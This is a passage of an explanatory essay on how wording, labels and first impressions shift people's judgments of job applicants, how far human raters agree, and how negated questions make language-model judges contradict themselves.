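Simple mistakes would have much the same effect, because some people asked to reject an option will carelessly pick the one they like. By a rough calculation from the published shares, such mistakes by 20% to 27% of the rejecting group would produce the results for the candidates and the two successful lottery problems. That is a high error rate, and excluding inattentive participants did not change Chandrashekar and colleagues' findings, so carelessness is probably only part of the explanation.

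Compatibility explains the reversal in the first new custody problem, but accentuation and mistakes can't. Either of those would weaken people's preference for Parent B when they were denying custody, but wouldn't turn it into a preference for Parent A.

The failures are as informative as the successes to someone choosing between two applicants. Whether "hire" and "drop" get different answers seems to depend on how good and how mixed each record looks to the judges. Either wording could help or hurt the museum applicant, and the manager would have to try both to find out.

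### Long lists and short lists

Employers also accept and reject applicants without a fixed number to keep. In a 1987 study of interview screening by the management researchers Vandra Huber, Margaret Neale and Gregory Northcraft, people who had to reject unsuitable applicants kept more applicants under consideration than people who had to accept suitable ones.

Two recruiters may agree about every applicant and still produce very different interview lists if one picks out the good applicants and the other removes the bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of 20 applications are clearly good, seven are clearly bad and eight are in between. The first recruiter will interview five people and the second will interview 13. The eight in between start off the first recruiter's list and on the second's, and they stay there because nothing about them seems strong enough to justify moving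 them.

The recruiters may also have understood their instructions correctly. A manager who says "throw out the hopeless ones" probably wants a longer list than one who says "find me the good ones." A manager who wants a particular number of interviews would be safer stating that number.

The way someone's record is described can also affect the verdict, which psychologists call attribute framing. In a 1993 experiment by the management researcher Kenneth Dunegan, people allocated more money to a project team when they read that 30 of its last 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 of the 50 had failed. A listener may reasonably suspect that a speaker who counts the failures is unimpressed, as with McKenzie and colleagues' half-empty cup.

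A summary leaves much more room than a verbatim transcript to present the same facts favorably or unfavorably. If the museum applicant made the phone calls she was supposed to make on 12 days out of 20, one summary could accurately report those 12 days and another the eight days she missed. An employer who compares verdicts based on different summaries may only be comparing how the writers chose to report the facts.

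### How well the results hold up

Experiments in which people judged someone from a description or from memory changed the request in different ways, and later evidence supports some of their results much better than others.

| What changed | Could judges see the evidence? | Effect on the verdict | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job in the question (Snyder and Cantor) | No | Higher rating for the named job, but only when people rated both jobs | Blyth found no reliable effect on ratings |
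| The trait in the question, with a matching profile (Burchell) | No | 2.3 points out of 24 | One experiment, two targets |
| The examples people had to list about themselves (Davies) | No | 1.5 to 1.7 points on a ten-point scale | Found in two experiments by the same researcher |
| Awarding or denying custody (Shafir) | Yes | 19 points in 1993 | Failed three times with the original parents, succeeded twice with new ones |

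Only the custody problem in the table compares equivalent wordings, as Hwang and colleagues did with models. It is also the only one where people could see the evidence, which was five short facts about each parent. None of these experiments changed only the question while people kept a full interview transcript.

A transcript could make wording matter less, since a careful reader can go back and check. It could also make wording matter more, because half an hour of talk contains far more mixed evidence than five facts do, and a reader looking for shyness or charm will usually find some. The custody dispute does little to predict which will happen. Even with ten attributes, Shafir and Cheek could recover the effect only after asking people how good or bad each one sounded.

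## Do labels and first impressions change how the same interview is read?

Judges have usually heard something about a person before they read the transcript. The museum applicant's file might contain a note that a friend of the director recommended her, or that another department turned her down. In most of the experiments below, all the judges answer the same question about the same person, and only this background information varies.

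### Applicant or patient

In 1974 the psychologists Langer and Abelson videotaped one of them interviewing a man who had recently applied for a new job, then showed the tape to clinicians. They told half the clinicians that he was a job applicant and the other half that he was a patient. Some of the clinicians were behavior therapists, who concentrate on what people do, and others were psychoanalytic therapists, who look for hidden conflicts.

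The behavior therapists described the man as fairly well adjusted under either label, but the analysts described him as significantly more disturbed when they believed he was a patient. The psychologist Throckmorton quotes some analysts who thought they were watching a job applicant and called him "candid and innovative" and "ordinary, straightforward." Others, who thought they were watching a patient, called him "frightened of his own aggressive impulses" and a "passive, dependent type."

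The groups may have compared the man with different kinds of people, as in the demonstration where 9 got a higher rating than 221. But a clinician who compared him with other patients should have found him rather healthy, so different standards would have pushed the ratings in the opposite direction from the result.

The contrast between the two schools is harder to interpret. Langer and Abelson couldn't assign clinicians to a school at random, so the groups may also have differed in age, workplace or the patients they usually saw. The behavior therapists' ratings changed less with the label, but ratings can also be stable because a judge ignores useful information, and no one knew how well adjusted the man really was.

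### What a label is worth

The label might have given clinicians useful information about the man on the tape. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people who come to a clinic as patients have a serious problem, compared with 10% of people who apply for jobs. The man talks calmly and sensibly, which people without a serious problem do four times as often as people with one. A clinician who combines these facts correctly will put his chance of having a serious problem at 27% if he is labeled a patient and 3% if he is labeled an applicant. Two clinicians given different labels can therefore judge the same tape very differently and both be right, given what they were told.

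But the calm interview should lower both clinicians' estimates, whether they started at 60% or 10%. A clinician who becomes more worried about the patient after watching him talk sensibly has let the label change how they interpret the tape. We can't tell from Langer and Abelson's adjustment ratings whether clinicians did this or used the label reasonably. The analysts' descriptions are more suspicious because they are about the man's behavior and motives, and it is hard to see how the word "patient" could justify finding "considerable hostility" in him.

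A judge can also count a label twice. Suppose a label doubles the odds that someone has a problem, which should raise a probability of 50% to 67%. The interview is ambiguous, so it should not change that figure. If the judge reads the ambiguous answers as signs of a problem only because of the label, and doubles the odds again, the probability rises to 80%. The judge will also feel well informed, because the label and the interview seem to support the same conclusion independently.

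Even a judge who avoids this needs to know how common the problem is among people with the label. The Psychonomic Society's *#goCRPI* describes a 2016 study by Rottman and colleagues in which medical residents used disease rates sensibly, although some had the rates wrong. Recruiters probably have a harder time, because employers seldom learn how often applicants with, say, an employment gap turn out to be bad at the job.

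### A colleague's remark

In 1968 the psychologist Maurice Temerlin used a much stronger label. He had an actor play a mentally healthy scientist who had read a book about psychology and wanted to discuss it. Before the recording was played, some clinicians heard that an experienced psychiatrist considered the scientist a "very interesting man because he looked neurotic, but actually was quite psychotic."

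The clinicians then chose a diagnosis from a list of 30 options that included a healthy personality. According to Themantic Education (2019), a teaching site, 60% of the psychiatrists who had heard the remark chose a psychotic disorder, as did 28% of the clinical psychologists and 11% of the graduate students in psychology. Nobody chose one in the control groups, who had heard either nothing about the man or that he was healthy. The groups who heard the remark were small (25 psychiatrists, 25 psychologists and 45 students), so the 60% is 15 people.

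The remark was also hard to refute. If a man is psychotic but doesn't look it, he should seem fairly normal in an interview, so seeming normal is little evidence against the diagnosis. A clinician who trusted the psychiatrist had little reason to change her mind after hearing the recording. She may have diagnosed psychosis without detecting any sign of it, because a colleague with more information had said the man was psychotic.

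Relying on an earlier diagnosis can be reasonable, since a psychiatrist who has examined a man may well know more about him than a listener can learn from a recording. But the second diagnosis is then not an independent opinion.

The psychiatrists may have followed the remark more often because it came from a member of their own profession. A 1975 experiment by Di Nardo fits this explanation. Graduate students in clinical psychology rated written case histories after hearing that two psychiatrists, two psychologists or nobody had called the patient psychotic. The psychiatrists' opinion led the students to see more illness, although no student diagnosed psychosis. The psychologists' opinion had no effect. Because the students were reading, the influence of a remark does not depend on seeing or hearing the patient.

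Labels in ordinary records are often less obvious than a diagnosis. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* describes an experiment in which 413 medical students and residents read one of two chart notes about the same imaginary patient, a man in pain. In one note, he was "in obvious distress"; in the other, he "appears to be in distress." Those who read the second, more skeptical note thought worse of him and treated his pain less aggressively. Even those who recognized the language as stigmatizing tended to respond this way.

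The two notes also differed in content. In one, the man's girlfriend was by his side and would need to go home soon. In the other, she was lying on the bed with her shoes on and asking for a bus token. The second note gave a few extra details, but none that would help a doctor judge how much pain he was in.

### Hannah's arithmetic

Psychiatric labels usually come from someone who has examined the person. Darley and Gross (1983), in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, studied much weaker information, a child's social class. They asked 70 Princeton undergraduates to estimate the school ability of Hannah, a nine-year-old fourth grader. One tape showed her near run-down houses and a bare, fenced school yard, and a fact sheet listed her parents as a meat packer and a seamstress. Another showed her in a leafy suburb, and the fact sheet listed her parents as a lawyer and a writer.

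Half of the students who saw each tape rated Hannah straight away. The other half first watched her answer 25 test questions, and they all saw the same test tape. Darley and Gross had arranged for her to get some easy questions wrong and some hard ones right, and to seem attentive at some moments and distracted at others. This made four groups of 15 students. Another ten students saw only the test.

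Before seeing the test, students placed Hannah near her actual grade whichever background they had seen. On a scale where one point is a year of school, her average mathematics rating was 4.03 with the richer background and 3.85 with the poorer one. After the test, the averages were 4.10 and 3.04. Students who had seen only the test gave her 3.5. Most of the new gap therefore came from students rating the poorer Hannah lower after watching her take the test. The gap widened similarly in reading and general knowledge.

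Students also disagreed about the test itself:

| Judgment of the same test | Richer background | Poorer background |
|---|---|---|
| Grade level of the questions | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Easy questions she got right | 94% | 79% |
| Moderate questions she got right | 69% | 53% |
| Difficult questions she got right | 37% | 36% |

Social class does predict school results, which could justify the students in taking it into account. Darley and Gross reply that low expectations may partly explain the link, and that students who saw only the neighborhood did not treat it as a good guide to one child's ability.

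Seeing the same evidence should normally bring viewers with different expectations closer together. Suppose one viewer expects Hannah to work at a level of 4.3 because of her background, another expects 3.7, and the test points to 3.8. If both give their expectation and the test equal weight, they will end up at 4.05 and 3.75, which halves their disagreement. The Princeton students moved apart instead.

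But the students may have held opinions about the poorer Hannah from the start and felt free to report them only after seeing the test. Darley and Gross kept the ratings anonymous so that students would be less likely to hold back, but they acknowledge that people may still do so when they know someone will look at their answers. When rating Hannah's traits, students could tick a box for insufficient information. Those who hadn't seen the test ticked it for 43% of the traits, compared with 22% for those who had.

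Some ratings did not fit the theory. Students who had seen the richer background rated Hannah as more motivated, sociable and mature, and the test did not significantly widen these differences. The students seem to have been willing to guess a child's character, but not her arithmetic ability, from her neighborhood.

In 1995 the psychologists Reuben Baron, Linda Albright and Thomas Malloy reported two attempts to repeat the main finding, and found roughly the opposite pattern. People relied on the child's social class when they had little other information, and much less when they had clear information about her performance. Darley and Gross had already had to explain a similar 1980 result from Locksley and colleagues, in which gender stereotypes affected people's judgments of a person until they read about something relevant that the person had done.

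Darley and Gross's explanation was that the 1980 study gave people a single clear act, while Hannah's test gave them evidence for both sides. They expected the bias to disappear if Hannah did consistently well or badly. That is plausible, and *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects* (2024) describes it as well established that facts contradicting a stereotype affect people's stated judgments. The museum applicant's transcript also contains evidence for both sides, so it is closer to Hannah's test. But a study of 60 students watching one girl is too little support for a theory about mixed evidence.

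### Working for one side

Social class and a colleague's opinion may both be informative, but who is paying for a judgment usually isn't. In an experiment reported in 2013, the forensic psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same files on criminal offenders. They led some of these experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense.

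The experts scored the offenders using two standard instruments for assessing risk. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores on average than those who thought they were working for the defense, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference that large, a randomly chosen expert from the prosecution's side would score the offender higher than one from the defense's side about 73% of the time. The differences were smaller on the instrument that relies mostly on countable facts, such as past convictions, than on the other, a psychopathy checklist that requires more judgment.

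These results are harder to defend than the analysts' verdicts on the "patient." Either side might hire an expert on any offender, so which side hired the expert is almost no evidence of how dangerous the offender is. No one had told the experts anything like "grade her as harshly as you can," and both instruments use the same scoring rules for everybody. The figures are averages, though, and some experts may have been unaffected.

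An agency recruiter is in a similar position if the agency is paid only when the employer hires the applicant. Even an honest recruiter may give the applicant the benefit of the doubt more often than the employer's own staff would.

### A man called Donald

The most heavily cited experiment on how people judge an ambiguous person used a weaker cue than a label. In 1979 the psychologists Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer had people make short sentences out of jumbled words. Hostile acts, such as breaking someone's nose, made up 80% of the sentences for some people and 20% for others. In what seemed to be a separate study, everyone then read about a day in the life of a man called Donald, who did things like insist that a waitress replace dirty silverware. The 80% group rated him about three points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10.

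*Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues, 2018) repeated this comparison in a preregistered study of 7,373 people in 26 laboratories. In the 22 laboratories with enough usable participants for the main analysis, the difference was 0.08 points. When people rated ambiguous acts without a named person, such as refusing to let a salesperson into the house, the difference was also 0.08 points, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. A researcher would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect this small.

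The original figure came from two groups of eight people. McCarthy and colleagues also report that the 1979 paper may contain a statistical error, a possibility Wyer himself raised. They cite a 2004 review that put the average effect of such priming at 0.35 standard deviations, about six times their own figure. They suspect that journals had mostly published studies that found an effect.

The replication differed from the original in several ways. It used new jumbled sentences and the less well-known of two stories about Donald, who was renamed Ronald because of Donald Trump. Students completed it in classrooms as part of a long booklet, so they may have hurried. They rated Ronald about seven out of ten for hostility even after mostly neutral sentences, so he may no longer have been very ambiguous. These differences might explain a smaller effect, but three points is a large drop for them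 to explain.

Psychologists still argue about other kinds of word priming. A 2016 review of 133 studies found that words had a small average effect on behavior, but a 2022 reanalysis of the same literature reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, according to Replication Index, a website on the reliability of psychological research.

None of this refutes the experiments on labels, because the hostile sentences had nothing to do with Donald and readers had no reason to use them, whereas "patient" is a claim about the man on the tape. But Darley and Gross's groups were not much larger than Srull and Wyer's, and small experiments that become famous tend to have unusually large results. Even if labels do shift scores, it would be unwise to expect a shift of a whole grade.

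### From the application to the interview

In hiring, the first impression often comes from an application form. Langer and Abelson describe a 1970 experiment by Huguenard, Sager and Ferguson with simulated job interviews. The interviewers expected the applicant to be either warm or cold, and this expectation affected their ratings. The interviews lasted 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and length did not affect the ratings. Langer and Abelson conclude that a longer meeting does not readily override a label. That follows only if the gap between the "warm" and "cold" ratings stayed the same at every length, and the gap could change even if length had no effect on the ratings overall.

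An interviewer who acts on an impression can also change the interview itself. In 1974 Carl Word, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper had white students interview black and white applicants who were working with the researchers. The interviewers sat farther from the black applicants, made more speech errors and ended the interviews sooner. In a second experiment, trained interviewers treated white applicants the way either the black or the white applicants had been treated in the first. Observers thought that those treated like the black applicants performed worse. Someone reading the transcript later would see the poorer performance but not how far away the interviewer had sat.

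In a 1994 study, Thomas Dougherty, Daniel Turban and John Callender looked for this process in real job interviews. Interviewers rated each applicant from the application form and test scores before meeting them, and the researchers then analyzed recordings of the interviews. When interviewers had a better first impression, they were friendlier, told the applicant more about the job, promoted the company more and gathered less information. The applicants they had rated highly also got on better with them.

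This study observed ordinary hiring and did not assign first impressions at random. Good applications may come from good applicants, who are easier to talk to, so some of the interviewers' friendliness could have been a response to meeting the applicant. The study also covered very few interviewers, whose habits may not be typical.

Evidence that first impressions affect the choice of questions is mixed. Sackett's campus recruiters chose much the same questions whatever they were testing for, and Tracy McDonald and Milton Hakel found little sign of confirmatory questioning in 1985. In 1988, Therese Macan and Robert Dipboye found that first impressions had some effect on the questions people prepared. First impressions may therefore act more through the interviewer's manner than through the choice of questions, and a printed list of questions would not control that manner.

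If the museum applicant's form looks weak, the interviewer may be a little cool and she may give short answers. The interviewer then gives her a low rating. A recruiter who later reads the form and the transcript together may count the weak application and the stiff interview as two separate reasons to reject her. The employer could avoid this by keeping the form from both the interviewer and the recruiter, having someone else score it, and combining the scores at the end, so that the form still counts, but only once.

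## How far do human raters agree about the same candidate?

Psychologists have often compared different raters' judgments of the same job candidate in interviews, and have usually found moderate agreement. The figure depends a lot on how they measured agreement and on whether the raters saw the same interview.

### Same order, different scores

In this invented example, two recruiters give the same five applicants scores out of ten, and the museum invites back anyone who gets six or more.

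| | First recruiter | Second recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Applicant 2 | 8 | 6 |
| The woman with the quiz night | 7 | 5 |
| Applicant 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Applicant 5 | 5 | 3 |

The second recruiter scores each applicant two points lower but ranks them in the same order. The inter-rater correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is 1, and it would still be 1 if the gap were one point or three.

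The intraclass correlation can take severity into account. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* treats each score as an overall average plus a part for the target, a part for the rater and a leftover error. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance, or spread, in the scores that comes from the targets:

ICC = target variance / (target variance + rater variance + error variance)

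In the table, the variance is 2.5 between applicants and 2 between recruiters, with no error, so the ICC is 2.5/4.5, or 0.56. Another version of the ICC leaves out the variance between recruiters and equals 1, as the ordinary correlation does.

For verdicts such as yes and no, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

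The recruiters agree about three of the five applicants, or 60%. The first says yes to 80% and the second to 40%, so they would agree 44% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6). Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44), or 0.29. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, cites a guideline that calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, but warns that kappas from different studies aren't comparable unless each verdict is equally common across the studies. If the museum raises its pass mark to eight, the recruiters still agree about three of the five applicants, but kappa drops to zero because the second recruiter now rejects everyone.

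The best measure of agreement depends on how the employer will use the scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out that differences in severity matter mainly when there is a fixed cutoff. The museum has one, so one recruiter invites the woman with the quiz night and the other does not, even though their scores correlate perfectly.

### One interview or two

Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch (2013), in *Employment Interview Reliability*, combined 125 reliability figures with a total sample of 32,428. The average was 0.74 for panel interviews, where the raters see the applicant together, and 0.44 for interviewers who met the applicant separately. If scores follow a bell curve, two panel members would agree on which of two random applicants is better about 77% of the time, and two separate interviewers about 65%, compared with 50% by chance.

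Interviewers who meet the same applicant separately can disagree for three reasons. The applicant may phrase an answer better in one interview than in the other, or may be tired or nervous on one of the days. The interviewers may also judge the same answer differently, which researchers call conspect error. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2013), in *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making*, prefer figures from separate interviews because these reflect all three kinds of error. Panel members hear the same answers on the same day, so only conspect error can make their scores differ.

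An employer who wants to know how well an interview measures a person should therefore use the lower figure. The higher figure better predicts how closely two readers of the same transcript will agree.

The gap between the figures also shows roughly where disagreement comes from. If the two kinds of interview are otherwise alike, 44% of the variance in ratings comes from differences between applicants that show up in both interviews, 30% from what happened in one particular interview, and 26% from differences between raters who heard the same answers. More than half of the disagreement between separate interviewers would then come from hearing different answers.

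Unlike people reading a transcript alone, panel members can see each other nod or frown, which may bring their scores closer together. They also hear the applicant's voice, and it is unclear whether raters would agree more or less without it.

### What structure does

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a standard scale. Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995) combined 111 inter-rater reliability figures to see how much this improves agreement. They found an average reliability of 0.59 for highly structured individual interviews and 0.37 for unstructured ones, as reported in *The Employment Interview* (Judge, Higgins and Cable, 2000). Judge and colleagues add that employers mostly use unstructured interviews, so the lower figure is closer to what happens in practice. Standardizing the questions improved agreement more among separate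 interviewers than among panel members, as one would expect, because panel members hear the same questions anyway.

The most structured interviews may not be the most reliable. Conway and colleagues distinguished five levels of structure, and figures in Oh and colleagues' chapter imply a reliability of about 0.65 for the fourth level and 0.59 for the fifth, the most structured. Huffcutt and colleagues also found that highly structured separate interviews were less reliable than they had expected. Perhaps interviewers who aren't allowed to follow up on a vague answer have to guess what it meant.

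Reliability also depends on how much the targets differ. Two recruiters will easily agree that a superb applicant is better than a hopeless one, but may disagree about two good ones. Oh and colleagues note that Conway's figures come from people who already had the job, and they take the standard deviation of interview scores in such groups to be 68% of the figure for applicants. They then estimate the reliability among applicants with this formula, where u is 0.68:

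reliability among applicants = 1 − u² × (1 − reliability among employees)

This raises the figure for unstructured interviews from 0.37 to 0.71. The formula assumes that raters make errors of the same size in both groups, so the whole increase comes from the greater variety of the applicants. A figure for human agreement is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how varied the applicants were.

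### Supervisors who know the person

Supervisors don't agree especially well either, even though they may have years with someone and an interviewer may have only half an hour. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) found an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same person's overall performance. Ratings by the same supervisor at different times agreed much more closely, with a correlation of 0.81.

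Most of the people in that analysis came from one very large study. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, later combined 224 samples and found a reliability of 0.61 for ratings that researchers collected for their own studies, but 0.45 for ratings that employers used for decisions such as pay and promotion. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) used a method that keeps large studies from dominating the result, and found a reliability of 0.65 overall, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other workers. It advises against using a single average for all jobs.

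Psychologists disagree about whether differences between supervisors' ratings of the same worker are errors. Viswesvaran and colleagues treat them as errors, since an opinion that only one supervisor holds may reveal more about that supervisor than about the worker. Salgado and Moscoso describe several objections, including Murphy and DeShon's argument that supervisors often care less about accuracy than about motivating people or staying on good terms with them. LeBreton and colleagues doubt that the correlation between two supervisors' ratings is a reasonable estimate of reliability.

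This dispute affects how accurate interviews appear to be. Researchers usually correlate interview scores with supervisors' ratings, then divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability to estimate what it would be with a perfect measure of performance. An observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.42 if the reliability is 0.52, but only 0.34 if the reliability is 0.80, as some researchers have proposed.

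Salgado and Moscoso's results partly support the critics, because agreement was lower when supervisors had more reason to think about the consequences of their ratings. But agreement was far from perfect even in the research ratings. Some of the remaining disagreement may be legitimate, for example when one supervisor sees a worker with customers and another sees the same worker in meetings.

Two people reading the same transcript have the same evidence, but they may still disagree because they want different things from an applicant. If one recruiter thinks a museum's front desk needs charm and another thinks it needs patience, neither is wrong to score the same woman differently.

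### Agreement is not accuracy

Reliability limits how accurate a score can be. In theory, a score can't correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its own reliability. The limit is 0.61 for a reliability of 0.37 and 0.81 for a reliability of 0.65. Actual accuracy may be much lower.

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of job interviews by validity, the correlation between interview scores and later job performance. Employers only learn how well people perform if they hire them, and the scores of those hired vary less than the scores of all applicants, which lowers the correlation. Researchers correct for this in different ways and get very different estimates of validity.

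In 1994, McDaniel and colleagues estimated that structured interviews were more valid than unstructured ones. Oh and colleagues reanalyzed the same data with a larger correction, and the difference disappeared. When they also adjusted for studies that may never have been published, the estimated validity was higher for unstructured interviews. In *Moving Forward Indirectly* (2014), Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch applied the same general kind of correction to a different set of studies and found that validity rose steeply with structure. Paul Sackett and several colleagues later argued that many earlier corrections had been too large, and they published revised estimates in 2022.

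| Estimate | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| McDaniel and colleagues, 1994 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Oh and colleagues, 2013, adjusted for missing studies | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Huffcutt and colleagues, 2014, first and third levels of structure | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

The figures for structured interviews all indicate that the scores have some value. According to Lumen Learning's textbook *Hiring and Evaluating Employees*, Sackett's results suggest that a well-designed structured interview may be the most valid selection tool. But with a validity of 0.42, the higher-scoring of two applicants would be the better worker only about 64% of the time. Two panel members would agree 77% of the time about which applicant is better, so they would often both be wrong.

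One reason is that raters can agree about things that matter little for the job. Judge and colleagues describe a 1995 study of interviews with college students in which the average applicant made 33 self-promoting remarks and spent about eight minutes of a half-hour interview on them. They also cite a meta-analysis in which self-promotion improved interviewers' ratings. If two recruiters both rate a confident applicant highly, they may agree only because they responded to the same self-promotion.

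Some interviewers may be more accurate than others, but this is hard to establish. In a 1996 study that Judge and colleagues describe, 62 interviewers each conducted about 25 structured interviews, and their individual validities ranged from −0.10 to 0.65. Judge and colleagues call these differences vast, but a correlation from about 25 people is very imprecise. By a rough calculation, 62 equally accurate interviewers would produce a range at least that wide by chance. *The Variability of Criterion-Related Validity Estimates Among Interviewers and Interview Panels* (2006) also reports considerable variation among 64 Army sergeants and other noncommissioned officers who interviewed 944 of their juniors, and the same caution applies.

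### The parts of a score

So far, we have considered only variation from the target, the rater and the occasion. To include the wording of the request, we need to divide scores more finely. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, which compared physicians' decisions about patients, used a model with separate terms for the patient, the physician, the interaction between the two, and random error. An interaction means that a physician differs from colleagues about particular patients, beyond any overall tendency to be stricter or more lenient.

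If wording varies too, a score for a job applicant has seven parts besides the overall average. The variances below are invented.

| Part of the score | Example | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Target | She is more outgoing than most applicants | 2.0 |
| Rater | One recruiter gives everybody low scores | 0.5 |
| Wording | A harsh request lowers everybody's score | 1.0 |
| Target × rater | One recruiter is especially impressed by quiz nights | 0.5 |
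| Target × wording | "Is she shy?" lowers her score more than other applicants' | 1.0 |
| Rater × wording | Some recruiters take "harshly" more seriously than others | 0 |
| Remainder | Slips, moods and anything else | 0.5 |

The total is 5.5, and wording alone accounts for 1.0 of it, or 18%. This share of variance, called eta squared, is the same kind of figure as the 4% and 6% in Burchell's experiment on heads of department. It excludes the interaction between target and wording, which accounts for another 18% in this example and can do more harm because it can change how the applicants rank.

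To measure all these parts, an experimenter needs several raters to judge several targets under several wordings. Each rater must also repeat some of the judgments, because otherwise the experimenter can't tell a momentary slip from a lasting quirk in how that rater responds to one target under one wording.

### Four recruiters and one question

Employers can improve reliability by averaging several raters' scores. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k raters from r, the reliability of one:

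reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one rater has a reliability of 0.50, the average of four raters has a reliability of 2.0/2.5, or 0.80. Averaging helps because individual errors partly cancel out, so one recruiter's dislike of quiz nights has less effect on the final score. Oh and colleagues cite an estimate that averaging three or four unstructured interviews would match the validity of one structured interview. This fits the formula, by which a reliability of 0.37 for one interviewer rises to 0.64 with three and 0.70 with four. Conway and colleagues found that multiple ratings were useful when researchers combined them mechanically, as in an average, but found no evidence that they helped when people combined them by judgment.

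Averaging can't remove an error that every rater shares. Suppose an employer gives two recruiters the same wording, and the variances are those in the table above. Their scores share two parts that vary between applicants, the target part and the target-by-wording part, so the correlation between the recruiters is 3.0/4.0, or 0.75, about the same as the average for interview panels. If the recruiters get different wordings, their scores share only the target part, and the correlation drops to 2.0/4.0, or 0.50. The overall effect of wording doesn't change either correlation because, like the severe recruiter's two-point difference, it shifts all of a recruiter's scores equally.

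An employer who uses one wording on every form will see the higher figure for agreement, but a third of the variance that the recruiters share comes from how the form affects particular applicants.

Adding recruiters makes the reliability figure even more misleading. For comparison, take the score each applicant would get on average across all recruiters and all wordings:

| Who scores the applicants | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the score across all wordings |
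|---|---|---|
| Four recruiters, same wording | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Four recruiters, four different wordings | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The recruiters given the same wording look more reliable, but their average is further from the score the employer would want. Even with a thousand of them, the correlation in the last column would rise only to 0.82. The exact numbers depend on the invented variances, but whenever a wording affects some applicants more than others, raters who share it will agree partly because of that effect.

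James, Demaree and Wolf (1983), in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, describe a similar problem when a group of judges rates only one target. A correlation needs several targets, so they compare the variance of the judges' scores with the variance that random answers would produce:

agreement = 1 − observed variance / random variance

On a seven-point scale, random answers have a variance of 4. If ten recruiters' ratings of the museum applicant have a variance of 0.5, the agreement is 0.88. But judges who share a habit, such as leniency, will give similar scores even if they don't share an opinion of her. James and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the ratings with the variance that the habit alone would produce. If lenient recruiters with no real opinion of her would produce a variance of 1, the agreement falls to 0.50. This adjustment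 requires knowing what the shared habit is and how strongly it affects the scores.

A leading question can also raise agreement between raters. If ten recruiters all answer "Why is she so shy?" and then all rate her as very shy, their agreement will be high even if she is not shy.

Published reliability figures, such as the averages of 0.74 for panels and 0.52 for supervisors, don't show how much ratings in hiring would change if the questions on the form were different. Raters in the same study presumably used the same form in most cases, and structured interviews keep the wording the same on purpose.

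## How much does wording move the verdicts of language models?

Most experiments on how wording affects language models' verdicts concern texts or moral dilemmas rather than people. In these experiments, the share of contradictory verdicts ranges from a few percent to more than half.

### Fourteen judges and a negation

Hwang and colleagues gave 14 model judges four tasks: deciding whether an answer was truthful, whether a comment was toxic, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a reply to a forbidden request gave usable help (jailbreak detection). The jailbreak task had 300 items, and the others had 1,000 each. Each judge evaluated every item twice, once with a question and once with its negation. Each time, it had to reason step by step, give a one-sentence reason, and then answer yes or no.

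The inconsistency rate is the share of pairs in which the two answers contradict each other:

inconsistency = share of yes-yes pairs + share of no-no pairs

Acquiescence is the share of yes answers minus 50%, which depends only on the contradictory pairs:

acquiescence = (share of yes-yes pairs − share of no-no pairs) / 2

A low acquiescence score doesn't make a good judge, because a judge that decided by coin toss would score about zero and still contradict itself half the time. Some of the results are below, with each model's size in billions of parameters (B) where the developer has published it.

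| Model judge | Average inconsistency | Acquiescence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.29% | +0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.51% | −18.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.42% | −3.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.89% | +2.41 |
| GPT-4o | 7.61% | −0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.00% | +2.19 |
| GPT-5 | 5.77% | −1.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.69% | −0.83 |

All four Llama models leaned toward yes and all four OpenAI models leaned toward no, while the Qwen models were mixed. Hwang and colleagues treat the lean as a property of each family, but four models per family, with leans of mostly one or two points, are weak evidence for that.

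Results also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity items but only 4% of the grammar items. Qwen 2.5 7B, half its size, contradicted itself on 6% of the toxicity items. An employer therefore can't assume that a model that judges consistently on one task will do so on another, or that a larger version will be as consistent.

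Chance explains little of this for GPT-5-mini. When Hwang and colleagues asked it each question three times in identical wording, its answers disagreed on only 0.8% of items. Three answers have more chances to disagree than two, so comparing this figure with 5.69% overstates the role of chance, if anything.

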